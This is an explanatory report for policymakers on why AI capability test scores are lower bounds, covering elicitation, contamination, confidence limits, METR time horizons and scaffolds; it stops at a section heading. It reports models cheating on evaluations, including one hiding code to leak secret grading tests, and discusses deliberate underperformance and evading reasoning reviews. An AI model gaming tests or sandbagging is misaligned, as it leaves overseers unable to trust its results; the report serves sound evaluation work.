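# Presenting AI capability test scores as lower bounds to officials and other non-technical readers

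## What it means to call a test score a lower bound

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as chemistry questions or exercises in breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes. The count depends not only on the model but also on the instructions the evaluators wrote, the software tools they connected and the computing they paid for. Another team with better methods may later get a higher score from the same model, so evaluators often call the score a lower bound, meaning that the model's true capability is at least as high as the score.

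The term "capability evaluation" is fairly narrow. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates it from impact evaluation, which measures a system's effects once people use it in real settings. Capability is also different from what a model tends to do. A model might be able to write a working computer virus and still refuse nearly every request for one.

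### Getting a model to perform

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The one that takes the least work is improving the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Evaluators can also connect tools such as a command line or the internet, or have the model write several answers and keep the best. They can build a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it use tools and take many steps. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Whichever techniques evaluators use, they also set a token budget, a cap on the text, counted in word fragments, that the model may read and write during one attempt.

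Changing only the prompt can turn a model's failure into success, even on a trivial question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo tested six prompts, 20 times each. The model recommended walking all 20 times when given the bare question, and it also failed all 20 times when the prompt cast it as an expert advisor. When Jo then added an instruction to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, the model got 17 of 20 right. With further details about the user, the car and the errand, it got all 20 right.

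The model was the same throughout. When Jo supplied facts about the car and where it was parked, but not the four-step instruction, the model answered only 6 of 20 correctly, so missing information was not the main obstacle. Jo's explanation is that the instruction made the model state the goal before answering. With the instruction, the written "task" was about moving the car in all 17 correct answers and about moving the person in the three wrong ones.

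A longer prompt does not always help. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports a perfect score for the four-step instruction on its own. The model gave fewer correct answers when the same instruction was placed inside two versions of a longer prompt, of the sort a commercial product uses: 0 out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other.

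### Capability, and the gap below it

Capability here means what a model would reliably do if it tried. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses. "If it tried" is shorthand for considering only attempts where the task itself best explains the output, which excludes refusals, memorized answers and habits that happen to give the right result. The phrase assumes nothing about whether a model has intentions.

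That last exclusion matters for the car wash because a model that always recommends driving will get the question right without taking into account where the car is. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each question of this type with a near-identical one that lacks the hidden requirement. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, walking is fine. Across 100 such pairs, all ten models tested acted as if the requirement still held when it did not, in 12 to 39 percent of trials, compared with about 10 percent for human raters. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a broader set of one-sided questions but did not improve it on the pairs. Jo asked only the version where driving is correct. Her result of 20 out of 20 shows that a prompt can get the model to answer that question correctly every time, but it is weaker evidence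 of a general ability to notice what an errand requires.

With those cautions in place, a short formula captures the idea of a lower bound. Let S(e, b) be the model's average score with elicitation method e and budget b. Let an actor be anyone who might use the model, from a hobbyist to a government. Then:

C(actor) = the maximum of S(e, b) over all methods e and budgets b open to that actor

Here C is the model's capability in that actor's hands. A single test uses one method and one budget. If the actor could have used them too, the test score is one of the values from which the formula picks the largest, so it cannot exceed C. Nothing more is needed to show that the score is a lower bound. (A lucky run can still land above the average, which is why a test needs enough repetitions.)

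The elicitation gap is the difference between C and the measured score. It can be large. According to research cited by AISI, elicitation can improve a model about as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. Nobody can observe the whole gap directly, because nobody has tried every method.

Taking the maximum score also accounts for the follow-up result on long prompts. A clumsy prompt lowers one score but doesn't reduce the capability, because an actor who has something better will use it.

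### The same score for two actors

Suppose evaluators can test one model on 100 exercises in finding security flaws, using any of three setups. The actors of concern are a small criminal group that reaches the model over the internet and a foreign intelligence agency that has stolen a copy and can retrain it. All the numbers are invented.

| Setup | Token budget per task | Tasks solved | Open to the criminal group? | Open to the agency? |
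|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50,000 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold with a command line | 1 million | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned copy in the same scaffold | 10 million | 70 | No | Yes |

If these are the only setups that exist, the model's capability is 45 tasks when the group uses it and 70 when the agency does. Evaluators who ran only the plain prompt would report 20. "At least 20" is true for both, but the elicitation gap is 25 tasks for the group and 50 for the agency.

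Now suppose the evaluators ran only the most expensive setup and reported 70. The gap is zero for the agency. For the criminal group, "at least 70" is false, because the group cannot get past 45. The score is instead an upper bound for the group, a value that the true quantity does not exceed. Calling a score a "lower bound" is therefore incomplete without naming the actor.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* deliberately uses this reasoning to get upper bounds. If the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for, those people could extract no more from the model than the testers can. The post's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The argument depends on a fair comparison of labor and skill, and the post acknowledges that no developer can stand in for the entire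 machine-learning research community, whose published methods keep improving.

A newly published scaffold gives an actor another method to use, which can raise the best result the actor can get from a model but can't lower it. A correct lower bound for a given model and actor therefore stays correct as techniques improve, provided the actor keeps access to the model. An upper bound, however, can become too low even if the model hasn't changed.

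A score reported without its test setup is hard to use as evidence of what a model can or cannot do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that when a capability claim omits how the researchers elicited the performance, it is really a claim about a testing configuration. The audit finds such omissions typical of the literature.

### Why success and failure differ

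To show that a model can solve at least 45 tasks for some actor, evaluators need to find one setup available to that actor in which the model solves 45. Showing that it can solve no more than 45 would require ruling out every other setup the actor might use, including prompts nobody has written yet.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test of an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from general release in April 2026. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The three successes show that the model can complete the attack, while the seven failures bear on how reliably it can do so. An attacker who can keep retrying may not need it to be very reliable. If all ten attempts had failed, AISI would have learned that this setup rarely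 or never works, but little about how the model would perform with a better scaffold.

More repetitions do not fix this. Jo's first two prompts produced forty failures in a row. Another thousand trials with those prompts would have given a very precise estimate of their success rate, somewhere near zero, but would not have shown that a third prompt could score 17 out of 20. Repetition reduces uncertainty about S(e, b) only for the setup that the evaluators ran.

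Specialists largely agree on the asymmetry. Mahran (*What Lies Beyond Perception*, 2026) calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below, and quotes Barnett and Thiergart (*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024) to that effect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*) note that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot, even as regulators increasingly require testing before release. "Only from below" is a little too strong when the actor is weak and well specified, as the criminal group was, but it holds for an actor whose skill and resources may exceed the testers'.

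### What officials do with the number

The people who receive these scores include ministers, regulators, legislators and the staff who brief them. Few have run a test themselves, and they often see only a sentence or a single figure.

Officials have to make decisions using test scores. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and, if necessary, to restrict their availability, according to Riegler and colleagues. US agencies have to judge particular hazards. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released a benchmark called DualChem to help them assess the risk from models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Legislators must first decide whether to write such tests into law and what should follow from a given result.

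Officials usually ask some version of "is it safe?" In terms of capability, they are asking whether anyone we worry about can use the model to do serious damage. Policies often set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A lower bound above the threshold shows that the model has that level of ability, but one below it leaves the question open. To rule the ability out, officials need an upper bound below the threshold that holds for every actor of concern.

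If the threshold in the invented example is 50 tasks, the model is below it for the criminal group, which can get at most 45, but already above it for the intelligence agency, which can reach 70. Suppose the evaluators report the 45 they got from the scaffold. "The model scored 45, below the threshold of 50" is true and sounds like clearance, but it is consistent with both cases, and an official who sees only the score can't tell which applies.

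A model can be called safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, but also because its safeguards keep people from using them. The US government relied on safeguards in June 2026. An export-control directive had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on June 30, after researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models' safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong." The researchers were judging how hard it was to get at the models' abilities, which left open how capable the models were.

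The dispute that led to the suspension was partly about elicitation. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic answered that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues argue that the finding applied to a combination of model, prompt and task, and that officials had no shared way to say how much the jailbreak had added to what was already available.

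Officials and their staff sometimes cannot find out how a test was set up, even if they know to ask. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the small federal division responsible for assessing new AI products has stopped publishing its research. A legislator who gets a score without the methods cannot tell whether the testers' resources were comparable to a hobbyist's or a state's.

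## Checking that a score really is a lower bound, and on what

A test score is a lower bound on what an actor could get from a model only if the score is not inflated and the actor could use the same setup. Evaluators need to check both conditions before anyone writes "at least." They should start by correcting any errors that inflate the score, because every later calculation uses the corrected number.

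Many of the best-documented examples come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. For most of 2026, METR based the measure on 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

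### Errors that push a score up

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test's questions or answers, so that the model can recall a solution instead of working it out. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, warn that well-known test sets often leak into training data, directly or as close paraphrases. Evaluators can guard against this with held-out tasks, which they keep private. If a model does much better on published tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, the published ones may have leaked.

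In March 2026 METR recalculated its time horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most results moved by 10 percent or less, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and the previous model never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at that type of problem in general, so METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result of a small test. That seems plausible, though the comparison can't prove it. Someone who needs a safe lower bound can start from the 7-hour figure, which doesn't depend on whether the model trained on the public tasks.

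Models also cheat, by which METR (2026) means exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

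The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. For a lower bound, counting cheated runs as failures is the safest choice. It can understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, but it gives no credit for solutions the model didn't find. Discarding the runs is riskier because the remaining tasks may be easier. In this case, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

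To find cheating, METR flags suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs before deciding the score. Reviewers can still miss a subtle trick, so a report should say who checked for cheating and how. Cheating may also be evidence of skill at exploiting software. An official worried about hacking would want to know that, but the report should present it as a separate finding.

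A test setup can also give a model unintended help. In AISI's hardest network test in 2026, for example, a setup error gave the models extra starting access. An attacker without that help may not be able to match the score. Evaluators can fix the error and rerun the test, or state the help as a condition of the finding. The same applies to help from people. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people stepped in during a run, because otherwise a headline result can overstate what the model did alone.

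The last error comes from trying many setups and reporting the best score. Capability is the highest true average across setups, but evaluators see only measured scores, and luck probably raised the highest of those. Suppose a team tries 20 setups on the same 100 tasks, that every setup has a true success rate of 15 percent, and that luck affects each one independently. The best of the 20 will typically solve about 22 tasks. Reporting "at least 22 percent" would be wrong, even without any cheating or leaks.

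Held-out tasks solve this problem too. The team can pick the winning setup on one set of tasks and then score it on another, where its earlier luck doesn't carry over. In the example, the winner would drop to about 15 percent. METR does this by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small development set, then running the model on a separate, larger test set. A team that has used all its tasks in the search needs to write more before it can report a score that isn't inflated by luck.

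### How much of the score could be luck

Even a clean score on fresh tasks includes some luck. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 6 of the 20. If the evaluators drop those 6 tasks, the model has solved 14 of 94, or 15 percent.

The usual way to allow for luck is a confidence limit. A one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit is the lowest success rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were that low, a score this good would turn up only about one time in 20. With p as the observed success rate, n as the number of tasks and z = 1.645, a common formula (Wilson's) is:

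lower limit = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Treatment of the six cheated tasks | Tasks solved | Observed rate | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 20 of 100 | 20% | about 14% |
| Count as failures | 14 of 100 | 14% | about 9% |
| Drop | 14 of 94 | 15% | about 10% |

A stricter formula gives about 9 percent for the last row as well. So a test that first seemed to show "at least 20 percent" supports only "at least 9 or 10 percent." The uncorrected score would have misled even a careful statistician, because its lower limit of 14 percent is well above the limit that the legitimate runs support.

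The formula assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from a larger pool of similar tasks, which is rarely true of real test suites. METR's tasks come from about 80 families, and a model that solves one task in a family is likely to solve the others. METR therefore estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculating the result each time. If the 94 tasks in the example came from a few families, the correct lower limit would be below 9 percent.

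It's easy to confuse this statistical limit with the lower bound that comes from imperfect elicitation, since both lead to the words "at least." In the notation used earlier, S(e, b) is the true average score with one method and budget, and C is the best the actor could get. The example then gives:

10% ≤ S(e, b) ≤ C

The left-hand inequality accounts for luck in the test results and holds with 95 percent confidence. Testing on more tasks tightens it. If the model had solved 140 of 940 tasks, for example, the lower limit would be about 13 percent. The right-hand inequality depends on how much effort the testers put into getting the model to perform well, so more tasks don't tighten it.

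The same calculation run in the other direction gives a one-sided upper confidence limit of about 22 percent. That limit applies only to how well this setup would do on more tasks of the same kind. With a better scaffold, the same model might solve half of them, but an official who sees "between 10 and 22 percent" could easily take 22 percent as the most the model can do.

### Tests that are too easy

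When a model solves nearly everything, the score is still a lower bound but no longer a useful one. Two models that each solve 98 of 100 tasks may differ enormously on harder work. A time horizon has an additional problem, because METR gets it by fitting a curve and reading off a value. With t as the time a human takes, h as the model's horizon and β as the steepness of the curve, METR's formula is:

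predicted success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon h is the task length t at which the model succeeds half the time. To find h with any confidence, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. Without them, the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this gave the model a better record. The formula allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real ones flatten the curve, which then reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

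METR added a notice in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR's March analysis puts none above 30 hours. The 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about nine times as long as any task the model had attempted. METR gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, which avoids quoting a number the test can't support. However, 16 hours is roughly where the test stops being reliable, and an official should not mistake it for a confidence limit.

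The uncertainty was already large below that point. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and does not take the estimate literally. A cautious reader would say "at least 5 hours." METR's March analysis found that most reasonable changes to the statistics would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models further, in part because the longest tasks in a noisy list tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. However, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. In the same analysis, a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while their doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent. The trend is therefore more reliable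 than the figure for any one model, but an official deciding about one model needs that model's figure.

METR has since extended the test with tasks that would take people far longer, and published results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On the new measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older set of tasks. Few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them, so evaluators have to estimate more of the lengths for longer tasks. In the older set, METR found that 80 percent of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length.

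Even an accurate time horizon is easy to misread. In January 2026 one of its main authors published a list of common mistakes through METR, and several of them would turn a true "at least" into a false one:

- A time horizon is not the time a model can work unattended. It measures the human labor that a task would need, and models usually finish much faster.
- It is not precise. The published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and the author had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5.
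- It does not carry over to other kinds of work. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.
- It does not tell a manager which jobs to hand over. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of 12-hour tasks, and some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

Comparisons between models need similar care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

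### Deliberate underperformance

A model that can do a task may deliberately give a worse answer, perhaps because it has noticed signs that a good result would lead to restrictions. Its score is still a lower bound, because the model can do whatever it did in the test. But this is another reason not to read a low score as inability. Mahran argues that tests of behavior alone cannot establish that a model lacks an ability unless evaluators assume the model is cooperating.

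Evaluators can look for warning signs in the model's written reasoning, if the developer gives them access. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating, so a single check can help identify both scores that are too low and scores that are too high. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, but noted that if later models showed far less misbehavior, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A clean reasoning record is therefore some evidence against hidden ability, but it is weaker evidence if the model might know what reviewers look for.

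### What the score is a lower bound on

A score that passes all these checks is a lower bound on performance in the test's own tasks, under the test's own conditions. Officials usually care about real-world ability, such as whether a model would help someone bring down a hospital network or replace a team of engineers. The score is not necessarily a lower bound on that ability, because a test can overstate it as well as understate it.

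Kapoor and colleagues explain why tests can both overstate and understate ability. Tests overstate it because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a model can become very good at test-like tasks without a matching gain elsewhere. Real work is also messier than tests, with vague instructions and changing surroundings. Tests understate ability when a capable model fails for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated users) or a limit on how often it can contact a website. Some tests are also too expensive to run many times. An experiment in which Anthropic's models wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, cost about $20,000, and few evaluators could afford to repeat something like that hundreds of times.

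As a complement, Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, which use a small number of long, realistic tasks. People may clear irrelevant obstacles during the task, and experts read the logs afterward. In their first experiment, they asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. The experiment cost about $1,000, almost all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

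This is strong evidence that an agent can publish an app with very little help, which a coding test would not have shown. It is weaker evidence about quality or reliability. The app's sound switch did nothing, and the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. We also can't tell from a single run how often other attempts would succeed. The paper describes such experiments as a way to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, meaning their best performance under favorable conditions. In this report's terms, the result is still a lower bound, because another team might do better. An official who sees both terms in one briefing could reasonably think one of them is a mistake.

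Other evidence suggests that the drop from test to workplace is often large. METR found that its agents' results fell substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

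In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares horizons for 80 percent success, estimated from METR's chart, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, but the ratios are better evidence that a horizon measured on one kind of work is not a lower bound for another. The test tasks are well defined while the internal work is messy, and METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

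The opposite mistake is to discount every test score by some standard factor. Most of these comparisons concern whether a model can replace a skilled employee, but someone who wants to cause harm may need much less than that. An attacker can keep retrying or fix the model's clumsy work by hand, and a test of the model working alone doesn't account for either.

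## How much prompting, tools and fine-tuning can add after a test

Evaluators can estimate part of the elicitation gap by improving their method and testing the same model again. To keep the effect of a better method apart from the effect of a larger budget, they hold the model, the tasks and the token budget fixed. With e₁ as the original method, e₂ as the improved one and b as the budget:

gain from method = S(e₂, b) − S(e₁, b)

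If the actor of concern could also use e₂, the full gap is at least this large. A fixed token budget can disadvantage a method that uses more text per step, so evaluators should also check whether the score stopped rising before the budget ran out. If it did, more tokens would have added little.

Evaluators should also score the improved method on tasks they did not use to develop it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators experiment freely on 2 to 5 tasks, tune the method on 70 to 80 percent of the total, and use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. Using fewer tasks makes the final score less precise. If a test has 100 tasks, the final score may be based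 on 25, and a result near 50 percent then has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Most of the gains described below would be too small to detect in a test of that size. The guidance gives its percentages as a rule of thumb, and evaluators with many tasks can keep more of them for the final score.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024 METR published an early measurement of this kind to help decide how much safety margin to leave for later improvements. It used 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and web research questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its scaffolds. It gave versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point their scores had leveled off.

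METR first measured the effect of OpenAI's own post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into one that follows instructions. In the same simple scaffold, raw GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30 percent. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then tried to improve on the 30 percent with three more elaborate scaffolds. The first used OpenAI's format for chat messages and tool requests, and the second added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the third, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. With all of this, GPT-4 solved 38 percent.

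The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Someone choosing a safety margin should therefore not assume the gain was zero. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, others may not find it easy to make the model dramatically more capable. *Frontier Lag* credits METR's 2024 work with showing that elicitation matters much more than the choice of model version, but this experiment does not support that claim.

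METR said its estimates of these gains might be too high because it had picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents, and had kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 agent succeed at some of their tasks. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5 percent was probably too low a starting point.

Other choices could also have made the estimates too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have trained less, leaving more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it skipped obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. The two open-source scaffolds it tried for comparison did noticeably worse than its own simplest one, so a careless choice of scaffold can easily lower a score.

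### Expressing the gain as training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a hacking test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on one scale, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. It answers the question of how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

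1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computing C.
2. Add the technique, such as a new tool or prompt, and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example from the paper, a small model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a trained checker picked the best. This outperformed a model without the checker that had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques reviewed in the paper had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, while the one-time computing they needed was typically less than 1 percent of that used in the original training. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives the gain as 5 to 20 in its headline and 5 to 30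 in its text.

An official can't convert such a figure into percentage points, because the conversion depends on how much extra training helps with the particular task. In the paper's data, 200 times as much training compute added 20 points on a mathematics test, and ten times as much added 15 points on a test called HotpotQA, which asks questions about general knowledge. If each score rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, then:

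points gained = points per tenfold increase × log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain)

| Compute-equivalent gain | Mathematics test (8.7 points per tenfold increase) | HotpotQA (15 points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 6 points | about 10 points |
| 20 | about 11 points | about 20 points |

The measure can also mislead on tests where extra training barely helps, because even a technique with a modest effect gets a very large value. One estimate in the paper came to 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues doubt some of their largest values. If a model cannot do a task at all without a scaffold, no amount of training compute gives a sensible comparison, so the measure cannot be used for many of the long, multi-step tasks that worry officials. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results rather than running experiments, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which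 their technique does well.

We can't multiply the gains from several techniques to estimate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each additional technique contributes less, but they lacked the data to check. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment with SaferAI, later tried to estimate how fast these gains grow over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed, especially on how techniques combine.

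### Comparing scaffolds on newer models

Many programmers use AI models through Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for software work. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR had been underestimating the best systems by using its own scaffolds instead of these. The post withdrew that criticism after a reader pointed out that METR had already checked this.

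METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with a very simple scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with a more complicated scaffold on GPT-5. When METR resampled its tasks to allow for luck, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat the more complicated one in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

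METR was not very surprised by the result, because companies design these products for a programmer who checks in regularly, whereas the models in METR's test worked alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. The comparison was also weakened because METR's adapted versions of the two products were rough and METR did not use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had made specifically for Codex. The researcher doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a substantial gain.

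Differences were larger on other tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending software, with a standardized scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code. On a related test, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by 15. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports a smaller gap for Opus 4.5 on a coding test, where it scored 76.8 and 77.6 percent in two open-source scaffolds and 80.9 percent in Anthropic's own. Extra computing may account for part of that gap.

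These results are compatible. METR had worked on its scaffolds for years, so replacing one good scaffold with another might add little, while a standardized scaffold isn't adapted to a particular model's strengths. METR's test also has few long tasks, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. Its result is good evidence against a very large gain from these two products on these two models, but officials should not take it to mean that scaffolds don't matter in general.

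A scaffold can also matter without changing the score much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. An actor with little money would solve more tasks with the cheaper scaffold, so the effects of method and budget can't be fully separated.

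*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when the total stays about the same. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but only 30 of those tasks with both, so that it solves 60 in all. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked could try one scaffold and then the other, and would solve 60 tasks with a model that two careful evaluators, each using one scaffold, had scored at 45.

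### Letting outsiders try

The people who run a test may overlook a method that others would think of. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of the nonprofit Palisade Research therefore invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. Competitors had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into practice systems or solving codes. The researchers set the difficulty of the first competition so that their own agent would solve about half of the 20 challenges.

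Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of the four came from a team that had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold, and another came from a person who had spent 17 hours. The total prize money was $7,500. This suggests that an actor with modest resources can sometimes get as much out of current models as a well-prepared team.

The same in-house agent solved 14 of 20 challenges in the competition itself, so the fair comparison is between its 70 percent and the outsiders' 95 percent. The 50 percent was a forecast based on older challenges, so outsiders did not raise the score from 50 to 95 percent. Even the fair comparison is between complete systems that may not have used the same model.

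The second competition was harder. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's own three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine, which Petrov and Volkov explain their scaffold was not designed to do. Largely for that reason, anyone who saw only Palisade's results would have concluded that AI could solve fewer than one in ten of the challenges.

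### Fine-tuning for the worst case

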